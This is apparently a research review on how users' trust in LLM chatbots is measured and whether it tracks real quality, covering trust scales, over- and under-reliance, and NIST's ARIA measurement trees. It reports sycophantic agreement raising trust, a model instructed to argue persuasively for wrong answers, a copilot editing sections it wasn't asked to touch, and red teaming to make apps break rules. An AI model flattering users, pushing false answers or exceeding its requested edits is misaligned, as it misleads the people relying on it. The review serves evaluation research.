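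Evidence can be thin even for an established questionnaire. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) credits Malle and Ullman's article with 3 of 13 recommended pieces of information about how they developed the current version. The count is low partly because many of the details are in Ullman's dissertation, and the article also reports a range of alphas that the checklist doesn't count.

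In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) asked five experts to try a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. The experts rated their trust on eight items adapted from a scale for AI. Their scores averaged 48.8 out of 100 and ranged from 31 to 59, all below the suggested minimum of 60 that the researchers used for comparison. But the experts also found that the chatbot left out parts of long processes and sometimes changed sections they hadn't asked it to touch, so their low trust may have been justified.

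## Do users judge chatbots along the same four dimensions?

People's ratings on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire usually form two groups instead of five. In later studies that asked people about language models, the answers formed one, two or four groups, depending partly on the questions. None of these groupings matches competence, reliability, human interaction and value alignment, but none of the studies set out to test those four dimensions, and most asked about only some of them.

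### How many groups do the answers form?

PT-LLM-8 is the questionnaire that comes closest to covering all four dimensions. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues based its eight items on TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models, with one item for each of the framework's headings. In 2025 they asked 752 people in the UK who used a language model almost daily or relied on one heavily to rate their main model from 0 to 10 on each item. Every item began "I trust my primary LLM will" and ended with a behaviour, such as giving unbiased responses.

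The eight items behaved as a single scale. In the half of the sample that the researchers used to look for factors, the first factor explained 64.3% of the variance in the ratings and the second only 8.4%. Cronbach's alpha for the whole sample was 0.90.

The published correlations also allow a rough test of the four-part scheme. For this test, accuracy counts as competence; performance across topics, fairness and data security count as reliability; clear explanations and response to feedback count as human interaction; and harmlessness and legality count as value alignment. If users judged chatbots along these dimensions, items from the same dimension should correlate more strongly than items from different ones. The average correlation is 0.58 within dimensions and 0.55 between them, which is almost no difference. Moving fairness and data security to value alignment hardly changes the result.

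Users did rate the qualities differently, however, with averages of 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for keeping data secure. Factor analysis does not detect such gaps because it uses only the correlations between ratings. If three users give a chatbot 6, 8 and 10 for competence and 4, 6 and 8 for data security, the two ratings correlate perfectly, even though every user rates data security two points lower.

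De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, narrowly favoured two factors over one. They surveyed 1,000 Americans for their Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) and looked for factors among the 521 who had used a language model. Four statistical criteria split evenly between one factor and two, and the researchers chose two because earlier theory divides trust into feeling and reasoning. They called the factors "closeness" and "reliance" and measured each with three items. The two factors correlated at 0.94 in a separate half of the users' answers.

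Neither factor matches one of the four dimensions. Closeness combines dismay at losing access to the model with time spent improving prompts. Reliance includes the statement "the last word is always mine". Agreement with it counts as trust, though a cautious user would agree too. The researchers dropped their only item about competence and hallucinations because it related almost equally to both factors. No remaining item covers whether the model explains itself or gives consistent answers, so TILLMI could not have revealed all four dimensions.

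There is better evidence that people distinguish what a chatbot can do from whose interests it serves. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 American adults read about a new chatbot before debating with it. The description said the chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants rated the chatbot on 11 items about benevolence, integrity and competence.

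Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966 after allowing for measurement error, so the researchers could not tell them apart. They combined the two as "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation but left functionality trust unchanged, which suggests that people judge the two separately instead of forming one general opinion of a chatbot.

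The 0.966 correlation between benevolence and integrity is a bigger problem for Mayer and colleagues' three factors than for the four dimensions, because both traits fall largely under value alignment. Participants had also read only one paragraph about a chatbot they had never used, so they had little basis for judging it kind but dishonest, or honest but unkind.

### Which qualities affect trust?

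Correlations between ratings can't show which qualities make people trust a chatbot, so Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed Gemini 2.0 to behave in different ways. For 58 participants, they set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For another 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings). Most participants were young adults. Each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot, covering all nine combinations of levels, and rated it on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

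The table shows how much the ratings changed when the researchers raised a quality from minimal to maximal.

| Quality raised | Rated competence | Rated warmth | Trust | Rated human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.97 | +0.86 | +2.31 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.40 | +2.83 | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.80 | +0.32 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | +1.31 | No clear effect | +0.49 |

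Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. Participants noticed the changes in competence and warmth about equally, so the difference isn't simply due to the change in competence being more obvious. But raising competence from minimal to medium increased trust by 1.97 points, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34. Competence may therefore explain much less of the difference in trust between two good chatbots.

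The experiment was also limited because it measured trust with one question and participants had nothing to lose if the chatbot was wrong. The instructions to Gemini listed confidence as a sign of competence, so some of the effect may have come from the chatbot sounding sure of itself. Warmth also differs from value alignment, since a warm chatbot can flatter its users.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, and also found that competence mattered most. The students rated seven qualities of ChatGPT and their overall trust in it on five-point scales. Together, the seven qualities explained 43.9% of the variance in trust. The last column below gives the estimated difference in trust for each extra point on a quality when the other six stay the same.

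| Perceived quality | Closest dimension | Correlation with trust | Separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Competence | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Predictability | Reliability | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use | Human interaction | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Transparency | Human interaction | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Ethical compliance | Value alignment | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Reputation | None | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Human-likeness | None | 0.14 | −0.01 |

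Only expertise and ethical compliance had separate effects clearly different from zero. The table gives the four-part scheme some support, because every quality that matches a dimension is correlated with trust and the two that match none, ease of use and transparency, add nothing. But those two have the same correlation with trust as ethical compliance, and a sample of 115 is too small to show reliably how much each overlapping quality contributes. The result for predictability is also questionable, since one student told the interviewers that more consistent answers made ChatGPT easier to trust.

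The average for human-likeness may hide opposite reactions. Another student said, "Any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it". If others found human-like behavior reassuring, the two reactions would cancel out in the average.

### When people want emotional support

Social qualities seem to matter more to people who use chatbots for comfort. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked survey respondents separate questions about cognitive empathy, affective empathy and how human the model seemed, but the answers merged into one factor, "humanlikeness". Privacy, personalisation and perceived bias each formed a separate factor. So users' answers did form four groups when researchers asked several questions about each quality, but these were not the scheme's four dimensions.

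All four were associated with trust. On a standardised scale, the estimated effect was 0.49 for privacy, 0.26 for personalisation, 0.15 for humanlikeness and −0.11 for perceived bias. These effects varied between groups of users:

- **Humanlikeness** was linked to trust in the UK and the US but not clearly in Italy and Spain. It was also linked to trust among people under 45 but not among older people.
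- **Perceived bias** clearly lowered trust only in Italy and Spain.
- **Privacy** had a stronger link to trust among women than among men.

An evaluator who fitted one model to all users would miss these differences. But the differences come from a survey taken at one time, so they don't prove that a more human-like chatbot would gain more trust in Britain than in Spain.

The survey also can't show that privacy matters more than competence, because it did not test accuracy or good advice as possible causes of trust. It treated the closest measure, perceived benefits, as a separate reason for using the model. Privacy and trust were closely related, at about 0.82, so part of the large effect of privacy may come from similarities between the privacy and trust questions.

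### Three layers across 125 studies

Marconi, Longo and Cabitza (2026), in *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue*, reviewed 125 studies of chatbot users published between 2017 and 2025, and sorted users' judgements into three layers:

- **A pragmatic core:** whether the chatbot is easy to use, does the task and handles conversation well, for example by recovering from a misunderstanding.
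- **A social-affective layer:** whether it seems warm and present, and responds at the right pace.
- **An accountability and inclusion layer:** whether it explains itself, is open about its limits, works for people with different needs and treats them fairly.

The review's layers do not correspond one-to-one with the four dimensions. The first layer combines competence with ease of use, which belongs to human interaction, and the third combines explanations with fairness. The review also has a layer for warmth, which is not a separate dimension in the scheme, and has no layer for reliability.

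The review shows what users and researchers have found worth discussing, but it is weak evidence about how many separate judgements users make. One reviewer coded the studies and derived the layers from reading them, not from factor analysis of users' answers. The layers also depend on what the original researchers asked. The review does support Kadambi and colleagues' main result, since it found that human-like cues in health care and customer service did not make up for poor performance.

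### Why users' answers can't settle what to test

Users' ratings can form one group even if chatbots have four distinct kinds of quality. Diners, for example, will probably give a restaurant similar marks for food and hygiene, because most of them can't see the kitchen and have to guess how clean it is from the meal. A health inspector still has to check the fridge, because good food doesn't guarantee a clean kitchen.

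Like the diner, the man on warfarin can't tell from one answer about ibuprofen whether the chatbot is consistent or whose interests it serves. If the answer is clear and sounds expert, he may assume that the chatbot is consistent and serves his interests. Kadambi and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, with participants rating the more competent chatbot as warmer too. Yankouskaya and colleagues replaced TrustLLM's "machine ethics" heading with compliance with the law because they thought users couldn't reliably judge a model's ethics.

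Two chatbot qualities can affect users differently even when users' ratings don't clearly separate them. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising affective empathy increased ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.46 points, more than raising cognitive empathy itself did (0.31). Participants evidently had trouble telling the two apart. Yet raising cognitive empathy increased their trust, while raising affective empathy had no clear effect on it, a difference that a questionnaire merging the two would have hidden.

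The choice of chatbots can also hide differences between the dimensions. Each person in the PT-LLM-8 study rated only the model they used most, and people tend to keep using models they like. To find out whether users can separate competence from reliability, researchers need ratings of some chatbots that are strong on one and weak on the other.

### What would count against the scheme

Supporters of the scheme could use these explanations to excuse almost any result, so they should say in advance which results would prove them wrong. That depends on which of two claims they are making.

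The first claim is that chatbots have four qualities that evaluators should test separately. Test results could refute this, but users' opinions can't. If competence scores predicted scores for the other three almost perfectly across many different chatbots, the other tests would add little. The study of more than 500 machine-learning models instead suggests that there are more than four qualities to test.

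The second claim is that users judge chatbots along these four dimensions. The pharmacy chain could test this claim by building one sound chatbot and four faulty ones, then having each participant try all five on invented prescriptions.

| Fault | Rating that should fall most |
|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers about a third of drug pairs | Competence |
| Changes its answer when the participant rewords the question | Reliability |
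| Gives correct answers in medical jargon | Human interaction |
| Recommends the chain's own brand when a cheaper product is as good | Value alignment |

Participants would need to answer several questions about each dimension and have enough evidence to notice each fault, including the correct answers and the prices. If each fault mainly lowered the matching rating, the scheme would describe users' judgements well. If every fault lowered all four ratings by similar amounts, even among people who could say what had gone wrong, users would have one general opinion and the scheme would not describe their judgements. The scheme would also be in doubt if unclear answers and inconsistent answers always lowered the same ratings, or if warmth still affected trust after researchers had accounted for all four dimensions.

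Liu and colleagues' experiment partly answers this test, since it suggests that users can separate a chatbot's character from its competence. None of the studies above varied reliability or clarity in the same way. Until a study does, customers' scores on the four dimensions may all reflect a single overall opinion of the chatbot. Customers should at least be able to answer "I can't tell", and a high share of such answers on reliability would show that the chain can't learn about it by asking them.

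## Does users' trust follow the chatbot's real quality?

Even if customers form only one general opinion of the pharmacy's chatbot, that opinion could still be right. To find out, an evaluator has to record whether each answer was correct and whether the customer followed it.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose the pharmacy chain shows each of two groups of customers 100 answers to yes-or-no questions about invented prescriptions. Each group sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

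| Chatbot's advice | Group A follows | Group A rejects | Group B follows | Group B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (70 answers) | 60 | 10 | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong (30 answers) | 10 | 20 | 21 | 9 |

Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Their rates are

over-reliance = wrong answers followed / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

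Group A is better than Group B at telling right answers from wrong ones, although trust in both groups looks perfectly calibrated on average. Both follow 70% of the answers, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. Group A's over-reliance is 33% and its under-reliance 14%, while Group B's rates are 70% and 30%, so Group B follows wrong advice as often as right advice. Group A's customers make the right decision 80 times in 100, and Group B's 58 times. Group B's customers would have been right 70 times in 100 if they had followed every answer.

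The table can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind, so the evaluator also needs people's own answers from before they saw the advice.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, measured calibrated trust as the share of right answers that people follow minus the share of wrong ones. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice. The chatbots gave the same information in different voices. These are the results for three of the voices on routine questions:

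| Chatbot's voice | All answers followed | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65.5% | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26 |
| Health department | 62.5% | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81 |
| Stories about fellow health workers | 84.4% | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15 |

The workers followed the neutral and official voices about equally often overall, but were much better at rejecting wrong advice from the official one. The overall rates are close partly because the official voice happened to give a larger share of right answers. If each voice had given equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the workers would have followed the neutral one about 69% of the time and the official one about 50%. Evaluators should therefore report the rates for right and wrong answers separately. The sample is small, and the 9.1% rate for wrong advice from the official voice represents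 one answer followed out of 11.

The storytelling chatbot had the worst calibration but was the most popular, winning 53 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons. One worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she already knew. That would not help users who don't know the answer, and a chatbot that falsely claimed to speak for a health department might do them more harm than a neutral one.

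Trust ratings can help predict which mistake a user will make. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who rated their trust in a language model below 5 had an under-reliance rate of 65.1%, and those who rated it above 8 had an over-reliance rate of 56.4%. The low-trust group's rate fell to 44.4% when the model gave reasons for its answer, and the high-trust group's rate fell to 42.4% when it gave reasons against its answer. Evaluators who combine all users' results would miss that the two groups need different help.

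### What users can tell from an answer

To reject wrong answers, users have to recognise them. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which give a measure of its confidence that users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with users' estimates. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

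| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations evidently left out much of the information in the models' internal confidence that could have helped users decide which answers to doubt. Users also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The overestimate would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. All three models are also old.

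In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the answers and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long answers had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling right from wrong (AUROC 0.54 for long answers and 0.57 for the shortest). A company could therefore increase trust in its chatbot just by making its answers longer.

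Users did respond to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most people didn't know the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with the model's 39% on the same questions. The man on warfarin can call a pharmacist, which is better than overruling the chatbot with his own guess. A test of whether expressing doubt helps users should therefore let them choose "I would ask someone" as well as yes or no.

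### When users look for faults

In one study, people who looked for problems in a chatbot's responses rated it as more trustworthy afterwards, on average, whether or not they found any. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses, across a total of 551 conversations. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report a problem.

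A user who looks for faults in a chatbot and finds none can reasonably trust it more, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased, and asks questions that would expose a biased chatbot 90% of the time. If the answers reveal no bias, the chance of bias should fall to about 9%. If the questions would expose a biased chatbot only 10% of the time, the chance should fall only to 47%.

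Most people's questions are probably closer to the second kind. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could easily miss subtler biases. They also took a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability. The increase in trust among people who did find a problem is harder to justify, though the chatbot may have impressed them in other ways in the same conversations.

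### When the chatbot agrees

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it resembles them. 1,000 people in the UK each spent a few minutes talking with GPT-5 about a topic such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against, and to be outgoing or reserved, choosing both at random.

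People trusted the model more, and thought it more competent, when it shared their opinion. On a standardised scale, the effect on trust was 0.22 for matching opinions and −0.07 for matching personalities. Introverts did not prefer the reserved model, and they trusted it less than extroverts did.

Someone with good reasons for an opinion has some reason to think well of a source that shares it. But here the researchers chose the model's side at random, so its agreement with a user was no evidence of competence. A sycophantic chatbot could gain the same trust by working out what each user thinks and repeating it.

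Participants also rated the model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, yet their opinions moved further towards the model's side when it disagreed. Some of that movement may have happened without persuasion, because people who give a strong answer the first time often give a milder one the second time. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a discussion, so we can't tell how much of the change came from this tendency.

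Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning about sycophancy can lower trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. Of the three banners they tested, one that said only "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. The sycophancy warning and a longer version that mentioned harm to relationships also made the chatbot seem less objective and reduced people's desire to use it again. But people felt just as understood by the chatbot as they did without a warning, and the researchers suggest that this feeling may be how sycophancy influences them.

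The experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless. Before it began, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. They tested two sycophancy warnings on two outcomes, and only one of the four results, the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends, rules out a benefit that large. An evaluator who adds a warning to a chatbot should therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance again.

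### Does trust come from design or competence?

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that trust in chatbots comes largely from design that exploits cognitive biases. They point out that factory operators learn how far to trust a machine through training, set procedures and watching it work, while chatbot users get a fluent conversation instead. Authority bias may lead users to assume that a chatbot that sounds knowledgeable is right. The halo effect may lead them to take one good quality, such as politeness, as a sign of others, such as accuracy.

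Gulati and Oliver name four drivers of trust: fluent language, human-like presence, consistent and prompt replies, and convenience. None of these requires the chatbot to serve the user's interests, so Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of it as a skilled salesperson for the company that runs it. They also argue that users could trust a more trustworthy chatbot less. If a company disclosed its chatbot's error rates and its use of personal data, as European guidelines on trustworthy AI encourage, users might realize that the chatbot is less competent than they had thought and lose trust in it.

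The paper has no new data, but several of the results above fit its argument. People's trust rose with the length of an answer and with agreement, neither of which made the chatbot more accurate. But consistency and usefulness can be real merits, so trust based on them isn't necessarily a mistake. Kadambi and colleagues also found that competence affected trust far more than warmth did, though their "competent" chatbot may have gained some of that trust by sounding confident.

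Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide a better test because they varied accuracy directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, even a false one.

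In the third experiment, 203 students had such conversations with GPT-4.5. The model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. The fifth was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answer each time | Students never told |
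|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students' reliance closely followed the model's record when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, the record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Users respond to competence, then, only if they can observe it. Gulati and Oliver's argument is therefore strongest where users learn the truth late or never, as with advice about a marriage.

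Even well-calibrated trust can also mislead users. These students had good reason to trust the model, but 67% of them gave up a correct answer because of it. Trust in a chatbot, however well founded, can't replace checking an answer when a mistake would be serious.

The conversation itself also influenced people. On the fifth question, a conversation persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for a one-line hint that stated the model's answer without reasons. But some of that influence came from good arguments. On the first four questions, among students who never learned the correct answers, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong.

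In the first two experiments, students had little confidence on the last question, and the model was about as persuasive on it when wrong as when right. People seem able to recognise a good argument when they know something about the subject, but they often ask chatbots about things they don't know. These experiments may overstate the danger, because an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake usually hasn't been told to defend it as persuasively as possible.

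### How trust changes with experience

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each question. Over the first four questions, the share of disagreements in which students chose the model's answer rose from 80% to 95% if the model was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and their reliance on the model did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". But the rise from 80% to 95% suggests that a good record can still add some trust, although there is little room for an increase.

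Feedback outside an experiment can be misleading as well as slow. If the man on warfarin takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and has no bleeding that week, he may conclude that the advice was good. But the combination doesn't cause bleeding every time, so one week without bleeding is weak evidence that it's safe. After several such weeks, the wrong advice could have increased his trust in the chatbot.

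Trust can also change within a single session. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, found that trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while people's confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. At that rate, an evaluator who asked about trust after the twelfth message would get a rating more than a point higher than one who asked about the same chatbot after the second.

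A longer study can reveal changes that a single session misses. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway three times over four weeks while they used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Over the month, some people found it more natural to ask the chatbot questions, while others became more critical as they noticed its errors, its advertising or how little it disclosed about their data. Several planned to stop using it. An average might have shown little change because individuals moved in opposite directions. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the study can't show how common each reaction is.

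Comparing frequent users with occasional ones is a poor substitute for following the same people over time. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* found greater trust among students who used ChatGPT often, but students who had been disappointed may have stopped using it. A survey of only current customers will similarly miss those who left after bad advice.

Records of real conversations cover far more people. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of cases, and carried on without visible objection in the rest. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved records may omit some links that users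 saw.

We can't tell from these records whether the 28.7% were the answers users should have questioned, because the researchers didn't check which answers were correct. Users may also have checked some answers elsewhere without mentioning it. The data include only answers to which the user replied, so if the man on warfarin reads that ibuprofen is fine, closes the app and takes a tablet, his decision isn't recorded.

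The pharmacy chain could measure how its customers' trust changes by inviting the same people back every week for two months. Each week they would decide what to take in a new set of invented cases, some with wrong advice from the chatbot, and the chain would calculate over-reliance and under-reliance separately. It should wait until the end of the study to tell customers which advice was wrong, because weekly corrections would teach them to spot errors in a way that ordinary use does not. It should also ask anyone who drops out why.

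## How can the results be combined and reported?

The tests give the pharmacy chain dozens of results, from error rates on obscure drug pairs to the share of customers who follow wrong advice. Its managers have to decide whether to launch the chatbot, and its customers will probably read only a line or two about it. Someone has to merge the results or choose which ones to show, and the rule they use can affect the verdict as much as the tests do.

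### A rating that depends on the user

Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings*, describe how a neutral party could rate a chatbot that it can't modify and whose training data it can't see. The result is a single level of risk (low, medium or high) that depends on what the user cares about most. The method has five steps:

1. Four automatic checkers score the chatbot from 0 to 1 on bias, abusive language, information leaks and the complexity of its language. Scores below 0.33 count as low risk, scores above 0.67 as high, and the rest as medium.
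2. Users rank the four issues by importance, or choose a ready-made profile that contains a ranking.
3. If many users have given their own rankings, a voting rule merges the rankings of similar users. The researchers used profiles, so they skipped this step.
4. Each issue votes for its own risk level. The top-ranked issue has three votes, the next has two, the next has one, and the last has none. The level with the most votes wins, and the worse level wins a tie.
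5. The evaluator repeats the process with other models, training data or users, where possible, to see whether the rating changes.

In the paper's example, the user ranks bias first, then abusive language, complexity and leaks. The chatbot's risk is low for bias, medium for abusive language and complexity, and high for leaks. Low gets three votes, medium gets 2 + 1 = 3, and high gets none. The tie goes to the worse level, so the overall rating is medium.

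The high risk of leaks had no effect on this result, because the issue in last place gets no votes. The chatbot would have been rated medium even if it had never leaked anything. Giving the issues four, three, two and one votes would not have helped, since medium would still have won by five votes to four, with one for high. Any rule that counts votes this way lets several mild ratings outvote a severe one.

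The rule also makes the overall rating depend mostly on the user's top-ranked issue, even when the user ranks four. That issue has as many votes as the next two combined, so its level is always the overall rating unless the next two share a worse level.

### Recalculating the published ratings

The researchers tried out the method by rating four collections of conversations, which stood in for chatbots. All four were rated low risk for bias and abuse. Complexity was rated high for the insurance questions and medium for the others. Leaks were rated low for insurance, medium for technical support, and high for the human-resources and restaurant conversations. The table shows the published rating for each profile. Where the stated rule gives a different rating, that rating is in brackets.

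| Conversations | Style first | Fairness first | Privacy first | Abuse first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | Low (medium) | Low | Medium | Low |
| Insurance questions | Medium (high) | Low | Low | Low |
| Human-resources chatbot | Low (medium) | Low | High | Low |
| Restaurant booking | Medium | Low | High | Low |

The stated rule gives a stricter rating than the published table in three of the 16 cells, all for users who care most about conversation style. The table rates the human-resources and restaurant conversations differently even though they have the same level on every issue, so a rule that uses only the levels and the ranking couldn't have produced it. The researchers may have used the raw scores instead, but averaging those scores with the same weights doesn't reproduce the table either.

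The leak score has a bigger problem. The checker adds ten pairs of secret messages to the conversations, trains a small dialogue model on the result, and counts how many rounds of training pass before the model reveals the secrets more than half the time. Up to 15 rounds scores 0, which means low risk, and more than 30 scores 1, which means high risk. This looks backwards, since a secret that takes longer to extract is safer. If the scale is reversed, users who put privacy first should see high risk for the insurance conversations and low risk for the human-resources and restaurant ones, the opposite of what the table tells them. (The technical-support rating would stay at medium, because the researchers couldn't run the test there and assumed a middle score.)

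The other checkers also give odd results. The bias checker, trained on news, gave its maximum score to "Which Company Has The Best Retirement Plan?" Such errors carry over into a combined rating, and a user who sees only "medium" can't spot them.

The profiles were more successful. In a survey of 51 people, mostly casual chatbot users or researchers, more than half agreed with each proposed ranking. But 43% ranked leaks first among the four issues, while three of the four profiles rank leaks last and so ignore them. One of those three represents vulnerable users such as children, so the restaurant conversations get a low overall rating for children despite their high published risk of leaks. Some respondents also asked for accuracy, which the rating leaves out.

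The researchers classed all four chatbots as "user-sensitive" because the ratings changed from profile to profile. They had defined a user-sensitive chatbot as one that users can sway into biased behaviour over time, but here the conversations were the same for every profile and only the readers' priorities changed. An evaluator who personalises ratings should distinguish between users swaying a chatbot and users wanting different things from it, because only the first is a fault that developers can fix.

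Personalising the weights makes sense for some qualities. A customer who is learning English has good reason to give plain language more weight than a pharmacist would. It makes little sense for leaks, because a leak can harm customers who never chose the ranking.

### Measurement trees

NIST, the American standards institute, has tried a different way to combine results in its research programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests applications with people as well as with fixed questions. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how well an AI system performs. ARIA still produces a single number, but keeps everything that went into it visible.

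It does this with a measurement tree, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define as a hierarchy with the data at the bottom, where each point above summarises the points directly below it. If a point v has points c₁ to cₙ below it, its score is

s(v) = f_v(s(c₁), …, s(cₙ))

The evaluator chooses the summary function f_v, such as a mean, median or maximum, and can choose a different one for each point. Anyone who disagrees with a choice can replace it and recalculate.

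Greenberg and colleagues also define when one tree ranks above another. Both must have the same shape and the same functions, and one must score at least as high as the other at every point. If one chatbot does better with ordinary users and the other does better under attack, neither tree ranks above the other, even though the scores at the top differ.

### What NIST's pilot found

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications covering three tasks. Pathfinder applications help plan a trip, Meal Planner applications suggest food that fits a person's diet, and TV Spoilers applications discuss a series without giving away the plot. The tasks stand in for more serious risks. For example, a chatbot that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

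NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators sent prepared prompts, such as a request for a Fourth of July barbecue suitable for a person with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes, such as planning their own meal. The red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires.

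Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations and made 1,582 annotations, according to NIST (2025). They judged, among other things, whether the application had broken a rule and whether its information was up to date. NIST converted the annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined them in a tree.

The scores for Application C, a meal planner, show how the calculation works. In the model testing branch, the five annotated items scored 9.00 (basic functionality), 7.00 (quality of responses), 5.33 (broken rules), 4.24 (outdated information) and 5.95 (another item on usefulness). Their mean, 6.30, is the score for model testing. Red teaming scored 3.39 and field testing 2.80. The top of the tree takes the maximum of these three scores, so the application's overall risk is 6.30.

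NIST published trees for three applications. The last column below, which is not from NIST, shows what each overall score would have been if the top of the tree had used a mean.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (maximum) | Mean instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
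| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each application did worst at a different level of testing, which supports NIST's decision to use all three levels. The prepared prompts alone would have made B look much safer than ordinary users found it. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task.

Taking the maximum prevents good results at one level from hiding bad results at another, but it also means that a score that is high by chance can determine the overall rating. Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores in model testing came from small samples, and those scores alone determined its overall rating. The pilot's trees don't show margins of error, so readers can't tell how uncertain the 6.30 is. Some items also barely distinguish the applications. In red teaming, all three scored 4.69 for superfluous information.

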